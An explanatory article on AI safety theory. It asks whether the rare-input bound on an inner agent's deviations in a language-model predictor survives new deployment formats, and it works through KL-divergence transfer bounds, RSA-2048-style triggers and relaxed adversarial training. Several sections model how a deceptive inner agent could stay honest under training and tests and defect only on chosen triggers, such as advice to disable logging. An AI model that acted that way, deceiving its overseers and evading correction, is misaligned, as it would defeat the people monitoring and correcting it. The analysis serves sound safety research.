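# Do new deployment formats weaken the rare-input argument about inner agents in predictors, or do only specific trigger inputs matter?

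## The rare-input argument and the dispute over new formats

The rare-input argument comes from AI safety research on language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. It is a response to the worry that a model trained only to predict text might come to contain a process with goals of its own, which predicts well during training and acts on its goals afterwards. Because training penalises bad predictions, such a process could pursue its goals only on inputs that the training text almost never contains. According to the argument, inputs that rare should seldom turn up in use either.

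The last step assumes that the text a model reads in use resembles its training text. But deployed models now read chat templates, tool outputs and long records of their own actions, and web pages contain little text like this. Researchers disagree about whether this weakens the argument.

### Next-token prediction and log loss

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of existing text, much of it from the web, in a phase called pretraining. At each position in the text, the model receives a penalty called the log loss, measured in nats, which equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually appears there.

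If a text reads "The kettle began to whistle", a model that gave "whistle" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats on that word, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Even a perfect predictor has some loss, because the continuation is uncertain. If "boil" follows "The kettle began to" 60% of the time, "whistle" 30% and "sing" 10%, a model gets the lowest possible average loss, 0.90 nats, by predicting exactly those probabilities. A model that swapped the probabilities of "boil" and "whistle" would average 1.11 nats, so its excess loss would be 0.21 nats.

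After each batch of text, gradient descent slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction that would have reduced the loss. It uses only the loss, with no information about goals.

### How training might produce an inner agent

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues explained how a trained network could acquire a goal anyway. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective represented within the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer even though it keeps water in a bottle, but the person who designed it was. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through parameters. The network it finds may sometimes be an optimizer too, because searching through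 plans is a good way to do the task. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, after a Greek word for "below", and its objective a mesa-objective.

Gradient descent, rather than a programmer, selects the mesa-objective, and several quite different objectives may produce good scores on the training data. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained to reach doors in a maze where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may competently head for a red object instead of a door. The paper calls such an agent pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the intended one on the training data but differs from it on other data. The extreme case is deceptive alignment, where a capable system behaves as if it shared the training objective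 when it does not.

An inner agent in a predictor is a goal-pursuing process that training produced without anyone specifying it. Hubinger and colleagues have in mind the network itself, running a particular kind of algorithm, and they warn against picturing a small creature inside it.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue in *Making inner alignment as easy as possible* that a good text predictor will probably contain machinery for long-term planning, because much of the text it predicts comes from people, who pursue long-term aims. Gradient descent might then lead the model to use that machinery for its own goals. They think this is less likely in pretraining than in other kinds of training. Once a model understands the world, "predict the next token" is a very simple goal to encode, so a deceptive model with some other simple goal has little advantage in simplicity. Log loss also rewards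 nothing beyond the current token, and knowing that it is a model in training helps a model's predictions only slightly. They expect this last protection to weaken as models improve, because understanding their own place in the world eventually improves their predictions.

The essay *FAQ*, which defends the view that predictors have no goals about the outside world, is more sceptical. It argues that an inner agent would need to be able to hide its goals before it had any, because gradient descent would correct any half-formed goal that affected its predictions. The most plausible route to such an agent that the essay identifies is a general-purpose search procedure that the model uses for most of its predictions, and that then switches targets too fast for gradient descent to respond. The essay doubts that predictors would converge on such a procedure or that the switch could be that fast.

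A deviation, in this argument, is an output in which the inner agent gives something other than its best prediction in order to serve its own goal. A model that continues a villain's speech in a novel with threats and lies is still predicting honestly, because that is probably how the speech goes on. The villain's goals are part of the text, whereas the worry is about goals that would shape the model's output whatever the text was about.

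### The argument, informally

The reasoning goes in four steps.

1. On some input, the inner agent departs from honest prediction because another output serves its goal better.
2. The log loss on that input rises on average, since the honest prediction was the one with the lowest expected loss.
3. Gradient descent pushes the parameters away from whatever produced the higher loss, and does so again whenever similar inputs come round.
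4. After long training, the only deviations left are on inputs that training almost never shows the model.

*FAQ* gives the example of an agent that wants to predict well over a whole passage. The agent might shift its prediction of an early token towards a wording that would make later tokens easier to guess. In pretraining, this raises its loss at the early position without lowering it later, because the rest of the passage is already fixed and each prediction is scored separately. If developers instead used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward, and rewarded the number of correct predictions across the passage, the same shift could increase the agent's reward. The argument therefore depends on the particular form of predictive loss, and it would be a mistake to apply it to AI training in general.

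The related essay *Using predictors in corrigible systems* argues more generally that if a predictor pursues anything beyond the current prediction, the pursuit must bias at least one prediction. The bias can still be very hard to notice. If a model made the kettle mistake on one input in a hundred, its average loss would rise by about 0.002 nats. On one input in ten billion, the increase would be about two hundred-billionths of a nat, which no developer could distinguish from the ordinary noise of training. The rare-input bound is the exact form of this trade-off, and it limits how probable the deviation set, the inputs on which the agent would deviate, can be in the training data.

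The rare-input argument limits the inputs on which an inner agent could act, but it doesn't rule out such an agent. An agent that predicts honestly on every training text is not penalized, so gradient descent does not remove it. In a 2021 discussion under the post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one participant expected any competent treacherous model to err less than once in a feasible training run. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* uses the term "treacherous turn" for the result, in which a model seems to perform well in training and then competently pursues unwanted goals once deployed, whether or not it intended to deceive anyone.

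The second step also has a gap. When a model's output influences what it is predicting, several different outputs may each prove accurate if produced, so accuracy does not determine which one the model produces. Both essays on predictors raise this case. It rarely arises while a model trains on a fixed archive, but it arises constantly in use, when the model writes the text that follows.

### What a deployed model reads

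Here is the kind of thing a model sees in pretraining, an invented paragraph from a travel forum:

> Does the 8:15 ferry run on Sundays? We drove out last week and the slipway was empty, so it's worth ringing the harbour office first.

When a user puts the same question to a deployed assistant, the question is only a small part of the input. The input opens with a special marker that web text does not normally contain. Next is the system prompt, in which the operator states that the assistant works for a ferry company, should answer briefly and must not discuss refunds. Then a machine-readable list names the tools that the model may use and the arguments each one takes. Another marker opens the user's turn, which contains the seven-word question about the ferry. The model writes a request to the timetable tool. Software outside the model runs the request and pastes the result into the input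 as a block of field names, departure times, a code for the days of the week and perhaps an error message. A further marker then starts the model's turn, and the model writes the one sentence that the user will see.

A chat template is the fixed layout of markers and turns. When a model works as an agent, it acts through tools over many steps. The cycle of request and result can repeat hundreds of times, and by the end most of what the model reads is its own earlier output and the replies of other programs. Chat templates, tool results and agent transcripts are all deployment formats. In each of them, the deployment distribution (the probabilities with which inputs occur in use) differs from the training distribution, a difference called distribution shift.

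The web has many questions followed by answers, program logs and structured data, and some pages reproduce whole conversations with chatbots. But pretraining text seldom combines these elements the way the new formats do, with the markers in place and a tool result arriving partway through.

Developers also train models on these formats directly. During post-training, they fine-tune the model on example conversations and apply reinforcement learning, usually with the chat template in place. A chat template is therefore new relative to pretraining but familiar by the time a product ships. The argument still doesn't hold, because the four steps above depend on predictive loss, which reinforcement learning does not use. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback is still a predictor, one that now predicts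 a helpful character, or has become an agent working for high reward. They consider the first possibility plausible but uncertain, and they think reinforcement learning makes it more likely that gradient descent will repurpose the model's planning machinery.

### Two positions and three questions

Some people argue that it doesn't matter whether a format is new, because the bound concerns the inputs on which the agent would choose to deviate. An agent waiting for a rare event it has chosen, such as proof that someone has factored a famous large number, will keep predicting honestly in a chat template as it did on a web page.

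Others argue that nobody can check such a bound after a large shift. The bound limits how common the deviation set was in the training data, but nobody knows which inputs are in that set, so nobody can say how common they are among tool results and agent transcripts.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), the longer paper to which *Making inner alignment as easy as possible* belongs, supports the second position with the premise that a model "could have arbitrary behavior off-distribution" if all we know is that it was trained on prediction. It proposes forming a view of what the model is doing inside and using that view to reason about new inputs. *FAQ* accepts the premise but expects mostly noise far from the training text, with scattered regions where the model acts like an agent of one kind or another. It sees no reason for those regions to share a goal. It allows one exception, a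 single deceptive agent that already governs the model's behaviour everywhere, and whether that exception applies depends on whether training would produce such an agent.

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three questions. Suppose the bound for some model limits the deviation set to at most one in ten million inputs, measured by their frequency in the training distribution.

The bound still holds under any new format because it is a statement about the training data. However, the same figure may not apply to the inputs the model receives in use.

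Whether the bound is still informative depends on how the new inputs relate to the training data. If inputs in a certain agent format made up one in a billion of the training data, the inner agent could deviate on every one and stay well within the bound. If users sent the model only text like its training data, the bound would carry over, though a service handling a billion inputs a day could still see up to a hundred deviations daily.

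**Does a deviation occur?** The answers to the other two questions don't settle this. A bound can be useless for a new format while the model still behaves well in it, because the model contains no inner agent or because nothing in the format gives the agent a reason to deviate. A bound can also be true and informative even if the model deviates once at a bad moment.

No published work up to October 2026 has shown an inner agent of this kind arising from predictive loss alone. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the machine-learning systems of the day certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers and that nobody knew whether later ones would. It is unclear how reassuring the lack of known cases is. By their definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and cannot be determined from its outputs. By the reasoning of the rare-input argument, a competent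 inner agent would also pass any test made of text like its training data.

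## What the bound says and which inputs it covers

A cap such as one in ten million comes from dividing the model's excess loss by the smallest extra loss that a deviation can cause. The algebra takes a few lines, but it is harder to determine a real model's excess loss and to extend the cap from the training text to the inputs that a deployed model receives.

### From excess loss to a cap on deviations

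An input here means all the text before some position in the data, and the training distribution P gives the probability of each input. After any input, each possible next token has a true probability, which is how often it really follows, and a predicted probability, which the model assigns. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the predictions lie from the truth:

KL(true ‖ predicted) = sum over tokens of true × log(true / predicted)

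The KL divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. A model's average loss on an input exceeds the perfect predictor's by exactly this divergence (*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, 2026). In the kettle example, the model that swapped "boil" and "whistle" had 0.6 × log 2 more loss from "boil" and 0.3 × log 2 less from "whistle", so its excess loss was 0.21 nats.

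The excess loss L of the whole model is the average of this divergence over all inputs, weighted by P. Suppose that every deviation costs at least d nats, and let B be the deviation set. Inputs outside B add zero or more to the average. Inputs in B make up a share P(B) of the data and add at least d each, so together they add at least d × P(B). The total L cannot be smaller than that, which gives the rare-input bound:

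P(B) ≤ L / d

Take L = 0.000001 and d = 5. Then P(B) is at most 0.0000002, or one input in five million.

An added loss of five nats implies a drastic deviation. If the honest prediction gives a token a probability of 1% and the agent raises it to 99%, the added loss is about 4.5 nats. A subtler agent could raise the token from 1% to 10% and add only about 0.07 nats. With d = 0.07 and the same L, the cap is about 0.000014, seventy times looser than with d = 5.

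A long harmful output does not have to add much more to the training loss than its first word does. In training, the real text continues after an attempted deviation, but in deployment the model reads back its own token. If that token was improbable, training almost never contained the resulting input, so the agent can keep deviating there with hardly any added loss.

The cap also applies to the deviation set as a whole and rules out very few individual inputs. In the example, an input is certain to lie outside B only if it accounts for more than one in five million training inputs. A particular ten-token passage has a probability of about two in a billion if a good predictor's loss is two nats on each token, and the opening of an ordinary conversation with an assistant is much longer than ten tokens. So the bound limits how often the model can misbehave across a large class of inputs, but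 it doesn't show that the model will behave honestly on a given prompt.

### A format as a share of the training data

Let f be the share of training inputs that are in some format, such as tool results. The deviations inside the format are some or all of the deviations in B, so they too make up at most L/d of the training data. Dividing by f turns this into a rate within the format:

deviation rate inside the format ≤ L / (d × f)

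If one training input in a thousand is in the format, f = 0.001 and the deviation rate is at most 0.0002, or one in 5,000. If f = 0.00000001, the formula gives 20, and since no rate can exceed 1, the bound does not rule out deviation on every input in that format. An agent that deviated on all of them would add only 0.00000005 nats to the average loss, a twentieth of the assumed excess loss. The bound is uninformative once f falls to L/d, here 0.0000002.

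The formula is pessimistic because it allows for all of the model's excess loss to fall in the one format. Someone who measured the excess loss on inputs in that format alone could divide that figure by d and leave f out.

The bound depends on how widely the class of inputs is defined. Suppose that 1% of training inputs come from conversations, including forum threads and interviews. Then the deviation rate over all conversations is at most 0.00002. But conversations in a particular chat template could be one in a hundred million training inputs, and the agent could deviate on all of them without breaking that bound. The bound for the wider class is low mostly because forum threads and interviews make up most of it.

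Developers can raise f on purpose. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) does this for a different kind of predictor, which estimates the probability that statements are true. It requires that questions about safety, such as whether releasing a certain answer would make a specified harm more likely, receive a fixed minimum share of the weight in training, so that wrong answers to them affect the training objective. That objective is an average of losses over questions, so a similar division works if each wrong answer adds a loss of at least d. With a minimum share of 0.01, and the same L and d, the cap on the share of safety questions answered wrongly would be 0.00002.

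Fine-tuning a language model on example conversations has a similar effect. If developers fine-tune with log loss, they can derive a second bound with the fine-tuning data as P, where nearly every input is in the deployed format. This bound has its own excess loss and applies only until reinforcement learning changes the model.

### Carrying the cap over to deployment

The format-share formula still counts inputs by how often they occur in training. Any conclusion about deployment requires a limit on how far the deployment distribution Q can differ from P. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) considers two standard limits, one on the ratio of an input's probability under Q to that under P, and the other on a divergence between the two distributions, such as KL divergence. Each gives a rule for transferring the bound from P to Q.

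The ratio rule is the simpler. If no input is more than M times as common in deployment as in training, then the inputs in B, taken together, are at most M times as common too:

Q(B) ≤ M × P(B)

Suppose a deployed model receives only inputs in a format with f = 0.001, in the same proportions as in training. Each of these inputs is then a thousand times as common as in training, so M = 1,000 and Q(B) is at most 0.0002. This is the format-share formula in another form.

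Strictly, only the ratios for inputs in B matter, but since nobody knows which inputs those are, M has to be the largest ratio anywhere. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) uses a similar coefficient to relate a language model's prediction error on general text to its error on a particular task, and it also assumes the worst about where the errors fall. The paper shows that the transfer can be much better if the errors are roughly random, because they then don't concentrate on the inputs the task uses. That improvement is of little help against an inner agent, whose deviations would fall where they served its goal rather than at random.

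The second rule uses the KL divergence between the two distributions of inputs, KL(Q ‖ P), which is the average over deployment inputs of the logarithm of the same ratio. It can stay small even when a few inputs have enormous ratios, provided they are uncommon in deployment. The derivation starts from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which *Wang's log-Harnack inequality for Markov chains and its applications* (2026) states as a standard result. For any bounded function g of the input,

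average of g under Q ≤ KL(Q ‖ P) + log(average of e^g under P)

Now let g equal log(1 + 1/P(B)) on inputs in B and zero on all others. The left side becomes Q(B) × log(1 + 1/P(B)). On the right, e^g equals 1 + 1/P(B) on B and 1 elsewhere. Its average under P is therefore P(B) + 1 from the inputs in B and 1 − P(B) from the rest, which makes 2. Rearranging gives

Q(B) ≤ (KL(Q ‖ P) + log 2) / log(1 + 1/P(B))

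When P(B) = 0.0000002, the denominator is about 15.4. If KL(Q ‖ P) is 3 nats, the cap on Q(B) is 3.69 / 15.4, or about 0.24. The bound therefore allows a set that made up at most one in five million training inputs to make up almost a quarter of deployment inputs.

A tighter derivation could not lower the 0.24 cap by much. Making B more common and scaling everything else down in proportion gives a deployment distribution that is 3 nats from P and puts about 23% of its probability on B. Reducing the excess loss L would not help much either, because P(B) enters the bound through a logarithm. Making L a thousand times smaller would lower the cap only to 0.17.

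Suppose again that all deployment inputs are in one format and, within that format, are distributed as they were in training. Then M = 1/f and KL(Q ‖ P) = log(1/f). The table compares the two rules in this case, for L = 0.000001 and d = 5. A cap of 1 or more gives no information.

| Share of training inputs in the format | KL(Q ‖ P) in nats | Cap on Q(B), ratio rule | Cap on Q(B), KL rule |
|---|---|---|---|
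| 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.000004 | 0.24 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.0002 | 0.49 |
| 0.00001 | 11.5 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| 0.0000002 | 15.4 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 0.00000001 | 18.4 | 20 | 1.24 |

The first row shows how much looser the KL rule is than the ratio rule. Moving to a format that made up a twentieth of the training data gives a KL divergence of 3 nats, and the ratio rule still gives a cap of four in a million. The KL rule's cap has to be higher because the same 3 nats could come from either spreading inputs evenly over a twentieth of the data or concentrating a quarter of them in B.

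Both rules stop giving any useful limit as inputs common in deployment become very improbable in training. For example, if developers add a new marker to the chat template after pretraining, inputs that contain it had zero probability under the pretraining distribution. The ratio for those inputs is then infinite, as is KL(Q ‖ P), so neither rule limits Q(B), whatever L was. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists new prompt styles, APIs and tools among the shifts that language models face, and notes that even perfect behaviour on the inputs possible in training need not constrain behaviour on those possible in deployment. Impossibility results for learning under shift state this idea more rigorously.

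The bound can still be useful when a few inputs have an infinite ratio, if those inputs are handled separately. Suppose 1% of the inputs a service receives are in a format that had zero probability in training, and none of the other inputs is more than ten times as common as it was in training. The new 1% could consist entirely of deviations, and the rest can add at most 10 × 0.0000002. The cap on Q(B) is therefore 0.010002, nearly all of it due to the new format. The KL rule gives no useful bound here, because the 1% of inputs with zero training probability make the divergence infinite.

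These calculations need M, KL(Q ‖ P), or at least the share of traffic that is new, and for real products these values are usually assumed. Bengio and colleagues also take transfer as a premise when they argue that their predictor is accurate. They assume that, as training continues, its answers converge to the ideal ones under the distribution of questions it will meet in deployment. They add that the resulting guarantee is only distributional, so after any finite amount of training there may be rare questions on which the predictor is far too confident.

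How much a shift worsens a forecast about rare events is partly an empirical question. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tested forecasts of a model's worst behaviour on tasks held out from the forecast. For the pretrained model, the forecast error was 3.08 on the paper's measure when the fitting and deployment tasks came from the same pool. It was 13.83 when they came from different families, and the error rose for nine of the ten training seeds. The experiment was small, and special fine-tuning reduced the error in both conditions. But the developers had chosen both sets of tasks, so the experiment did not test a shift they had failed to foresee.

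Some guarantees cover the number of errors made over time, so they don't require a distribution fixed in advance. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* gives such a guarantee for a system that learns by imitation.

### Two readings of the excess loss

All these caps start from L = 0.000001, and nobody can read such a number off a training run. Developers measure the sum of the excess loss and the entropy of the text, which is the loss a perfect predictor would still incur. *ANTE* (2026), a paper on coding agents, uses the same decomposition to show that an average prediction loss is only an upper limit on the entropy. In the kettle example, the entropy was known to be 0.90 nats only because the true probabilities were made up. For real text they are unknown, so a model with a measured loss of 2 nats per token might have an excess loss of 0.5 or 0.01.

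On one reading, L is this total excess loss, which includes much more than deviations by an inner agent. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* separates two ordinary sources: the information a model loses when it condenses the text so far into an internal summary, and the error it makes in turning that summary into predictions. A small constructed example in the paper has a total excess loss of about 0.388 nats. With d = 5, that loss would allow deviations on up to 7.8% of inputs.

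A large language model may do much better than the constructed example, but it would have to do hundreds of thousands of times better to reach 0.000001. Comparing it with a newer model gives a lower limit on its excess loss. If the newer model's average loss on the same data is 0.05 nats lower, the older model's excess loss must be at least 0.05 nats, because the newer model cannot beat a perfect predictor. The best cap available for the older model is then 0.01, and the format-share formula gives no information about any format that makes up less than 1% of training inputs. On this reading, the bound is true but far too loose to give much reassurance.

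The other reading compares a model that has an inner agent with a second model that is identical except that it predicts honestly on the deviation set. L is now the difference between their losses, which is P(B) multiplied by the average extra loss per deviation. The ordinary mistakes that the two models share cancel out, and a millionth of a nat is a reasonable figure for L.

But the inequality then adds very little. The difference in loss is small because the deviations are rare, so we need a separate reason to believe it is small before using it as evidence that they are rare. The rare-input argument's reason is that gradient descent would have removed any agent whose deviations made the difference larger. That is a claim about how training behaves, which the algebra cannot establish. Since the first reading gives caps too loose to be useful, the argument in practice depends on this claim.

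There is some dispute about how strong the pressure against a hidden agent would be. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers an idealised predictor that weighs every possible theory of its data, favouring short theories that fit the data well. It argues that a theory containing a hidden agent would be at a disadvantage in two ways. Each extra bit needed to describe the agent halves the theory's starting weight, so ten bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. Any work the agent did on its own plans would also make its predictions less precise somewhere.

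The two penalties can be compared in nats. Ten extra bits of description add a one-time penalty of about 6.9 nats. Two deviations of 5 nats each on the training data add 10 nats, which reduces the theory's weight by a further factor of about 22,000. So even a couple of deviations in the data outweigh a modest increase in complexity. If the data contain no deviations, that part of the penalty is zero. The remaining hope is that planning worsens prediction even on text where the agent is honest. The paper does not measure this effect and says that the threat needs more research. Gradient descent also does not weigh theories in this way, so the comparison is at most suggestive for real models.

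A commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a post about similar idealised predictors, doubted that limits on average prediction error could exclude an agent that is willing to wait. This seems right for average loss. Bengio and colleagues allow for this by sorting their predictors into bands of equal loss and then asking separately what fraction of each band is dangerous. They argue that the fraction should be tiny because a serious harm would need many coordinated errors. They concede that this estimate weakens if the harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss is nearly flat, and deviations confined to rare inputs are an example.

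### Whether gradient descent responds to so small a difference

The difference of a millionth of a nat is an average over all training inputs, but gradient descent computes the loss on one batch at a time. Suppose a batch holds a million inputs and the agent deviates on one input in five million, adding 5 nats of loss each time. Roughly one batch in six then contains a deviation, which raises that batch's average loss by 0.000005 nats. If the loss on single tokens varies by around 2 nats, chance alone moves the batch average by about 0.002 nats, four hundred times as much.

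Gradient descent uses more information than a person can get from watching the loss. It computes how each parameter affected the loss on every token and sums the results, and a token on which the model lost 5 nats through a confident mistake contributes a large gradient. Over a training run of ten trillion inputs, one deviation in five million would occur two million times. If the same mechanism produced them all, the gradients against it would mostly point the same way, while the random variation from other tokens would largely cancel. An agent that deviated as often as the cap in the example allows would therefore probably not survive training.

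Two things could protect an agent that deviated less often. First, the machinery behind the deviations might also help the model predict people who make plans, so training would steadily reinforce it and counter the pressure from a few bad predictions. Second, the easiest correction might be for gradient descent to teach the model to predict accurately on the inputs where the agent had deviated in training, while leaving the agent in place for others. Each such correction would shrink the deviation set and weaken the remaining pressure. How these effects would balance in a large model is unknown.

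### Inputs too rare to appear in training

When the deviation set is rare enough, the pressure stops altogether, because a training run contains a finite number of inputs. If the run draws N inputs independently from P, the chance that none of them falls in B is about e^(−N × P(B)). For example, if N is ten trillion, a deviation set with a probability of one in a trillion would come up about ten times on average, and the chance that it never comes up is about one in 22,000. If its probability is one in a hundred trillion, that chance is about 90%. In general, a run probably never includes an input whose probability is well below one in N.

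The independence assumption overstates how many separate inputs training covers. A document of a thousand tokens supplies a thousand inputs, but nearly all of them share the same text. If a property of the whole document, such as its subject or date, triggers the agent, the number of documents matters more than the number of tokens. Ten trillion tokens might be only ten billion documents, so a deviation set with a probability of one in a hundred billion documents could be missing from training.

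A better optimizer would not help against an agent if none of the inputs on which the agent deviates appeared in training. More data would lower the threshold, but only in proportion to the amount of data.

Inputs that rare can still matter. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a system may process many more inputs in deployment than in training, so training cannot be relied on to make a behaviour rare enough if even one occurrence would be unacceptable. A service that processes a trillion tokens a day would process as many inputs in ten days as the whole training run did. If the deployment distribution matched the training distribution, inputs from a deviation set with a probability of one in a hundred trillion would come up about once every hundred days. If a new format made those inputs a thousand times as common, they would come up about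 ten times a day.

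## The view that only the agent's chosen triggers matter

The bounds above allow the deviation set to lie anywhere, so they have to assume the worst about any format that was rare in training text. Defenders of the rare-input argument can object that this ignores how an inner agent would choose its triggers. A competent agent would decide whether to deviate or stay honest mainly by what it could achieve, and the input's layout would have little effect on that decision.

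### A decision rule for the agent

Suppose that before each output the agent weighs the possible results of deviating. If the deviation succeeds, the agent gains G, in units of whatever it values. If people catch it or training corrects it, the agent loses C, which consists mostly of the later chances to act that it would no longer have. With a probability p of success, deviating is worthwhile when

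p × G > (1 − p) × C

or, equivalently, when p is greater than C / (G + C). If the gain equals the loss, the agent needs better than even odds. If the gain is a hundredth of the loss, p has to exceed 99%. *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* (2026), a post on how a strategic AI could pass safety tests, describes much the same comparison in words. Such an AI would ask whether an action could backfire, for instance through retraining or lost privileges, and how far success would advance its goals.

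The deviation set is then the set of inputs on which the inequality holds. The inequality does not include the format's share of the training data, which was the deciding factor in the format-share formula. A new format can matter only by changing the agent's estimates of p, G or C, for example by suggesting that nobody checks the output. On archive text G is zero, because the next words are fixed whatever the model predicts, so an agent that believes an input is training text has no reason to deviate.

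The table applies the rule to some invented cases, with C = 10 throughout.

| Input | Layout | p | G | p × G | (1 − p) × C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking question in an unseen chat template | New | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.1 | Honest |
| Plain letter about switching off the model's logs | Old | 0.95 | 1,000 | 950 | 0.5 | Deviates |
| Agent transcript with real access to servers | New | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 5 | Deviates |
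| Similar transcript that looks like a simulation | New | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 9.5 | Honest |

In the cooking case, a user asks how long to boil an egg, in a template that never appeared in pretraining. The format-share formula gives no protection, since f is zero. The decision rule still predicts an honest answer, because the agent would gain almost nothing by giving a wrong boiling time.

The letter is the opposite case. An administrator of the computers that run the model asks, in a few paragraphs of ordinary prose, whether it would be safe to stop recording the model's outputs over the weekend, and intends to follow the advice. Thousands of emails in the pretraining data look much the same, so no measure based on layout would flag the letter, but the agent has more to gain from it than from any other input in the table.

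The transcripts have both the new layout and a large possible gain. They differ in whether the agent believes the servers are real. If it notices that the server names look made up, it behaves.

An unfamiliar layout might even make a careful agent more honest. *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* describes a strategy of behaving well by default and deviating only when confident that the situation is real. An agent with that strategy would stay honest on any input it was unsure about.

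### Waiting for the factors of RSA-2048

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, devised an example of a trigger unrelated to format. Evan Hubinger, lead author of "Risks from Learned Optimization", discusses it in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. In the example, a model behaves well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, and behaves badly from then on. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest, and nobody had found its factors when Hubinger wrote.

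The model can easily check for this trigger by multiplying the two candidate numbers and comparing the result with RSA-2048. Finding the factors is far beyond anyone's computers, so no developer can put them into a training example or a test. But somebody may well publish them one day, and then they would turn up in news articles, users' questions and web search results.

Matching the training format to the deployment format would not help. Developers could train on a billion transcripts in the exact template they deploy, including tool results and error messages, and none would contain the factors. The deviation set would have probability zero under the training distribution, so the rare-input bound would hold as well as possible, but the model would still fail when the factors appeared.

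Developers could instead use adversarial training, in which a second system, the adversary, searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and training then penalises the misbehaviour. Here the adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to produce such an input, even if it understood exactly what would trigger the misbehaviour.

Hubinger generalises the example to any condition that is easier to check than to produce. A date in 2030 would be a weaker trigger, since a developer can type a false date. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture in mathematics, would be harder still for the adversary, because nobody knows whether a proof exists. With RSA-2048, the adversary can at least show that a triggering input exists, since the number certainly has factors.

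Most opportunities offer no such proof, so the agent would have to judge from circumstances. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that a deceptive model would then probably have some small chance of mistaking a test for a real opportunity. Adversarial training might never find such a mistake, but the possibility of one makes the model slightly more likely to behave catastrophically than a harmless counterpart. A model waiting for the factors would not have even this small chance of error, because it could multiply any primes it was given and reject a false pair.

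The example supports a narrower claim than defenders of this view sometimes want. It shows that the layout of the input doesn't matter to such an agent, but the example still depends on distribution shift, because the factors have no chance of appearing in training and a fair chance of appearing in use. The shift is in the content of the input, which could arrive in a newspaper article as easily as in a tool result.

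### Relaxed adversarial training

In response, Christiano proposed making the adversary's task easier by letting it describe a bad input instead of producing one. For example, it could write the description, or pseudo-input, "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without factoring the number. Christiano's version excludes descriptions that build in the bad outcome, such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could be safe against those.

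*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* turns this into a penalty that training would try to reduce. For a given set of deployment inputs, it is roughly

penalty = P(some input fits the description) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that one does)

An overseer estimates both probabilities. Hubinger builds the overseer from the model itself, for example as a person who can consult the model while investigating it. If the overseer thought there was a 30% chance of the factors appearing while the model was in use, and a 90% chance that the model would then behave unacceptably, the penalty would be 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Honest mistakes do not count as unacceptable behaviour, so a model that only became confused would receive no penalty.

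Unlike the rare-input bound, the penalty weights the factors by how likely they are to appear in use. The overseer also needs to consider only descriptions of conditions the model could test, because a condition the model cannot recognise will not change what the model does. Hubinger expects the overseer to know about these conditions, since it can draw on the model's own knowledge.

Estimating the second probability is much harder, because the overseer has to predict what the model would do in a situation that nobody can create. Hubinger concludes that this requires transparency, the ability to examine and understand a model's internal workings. The overseer should be uncertain by default, so it would penalize even a harmless model unless it could inspect that model thoroughly. The proposal therefore needs a model that is both capable and verifiably acceptable, and Hubinger thinks it is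 unlikely to work if no such model exists. Using a model to oversee itself adds another problem, since a corrupted model would be a corrupted overseer. One remedy in the essay is to have an older version, which developers already trust, do the checking.

For predictors, the essay also suggests training a model that contains only a model of the world, with no objective, and inspecting it to confirm that no search process has developed. If that fails, developers could find out what the model believes about how training and deployment differ, and use it only where it cannot tell which it is in. That would keep the agent's p low, but it depends on the same ability to read the model's beliefs.

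Penalties of this kind might also remove only the misalignment that inspectors can detect and leave the kind they cannot. *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* compares this risk to weeds that evolve to resemble the crop around them. Hubinger's essay sets out a plan and the conditions for its success, but it reports no attempt to carry the plan out on a trained model.

### Why honest prediction might carry over

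The decision rule explains why an agent would not choose to deviate on a cooking question. To conclude that new formats add nothing to the deviation set, defenders of this view must also assume that one mechanism of honest prediction serves every format, so a model that predicts honestly on web pages will do the same in layouts it has never seen.

There are decent reasons to believe that only the agent's chosen triggers matter. The same parameters process novels, program logs and forum posts, and learning a separate predictor for each would waste them. A question about a Sunday ferry requires the same grammar and knowledge of ferries whether it appears on a forum or after a special marker. If the model computes what would probably come next and outputs that unless its decision rule selects something else, a new format changes the model's input but not its procedure.

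Two models can each contain an inner agent but differ in when it acts. Model A predicts honestly unless it detects an opportunity. Model B predicts honestly on anything that resembles pretraining text and pursues its own goal on everything else. If no opportunity occurs in the pretraining data, their losses on that data are identical, so neither the loss nor any bound based on it can distinguish them. Given a new chat template, A answers the egg question honestly and B does not.

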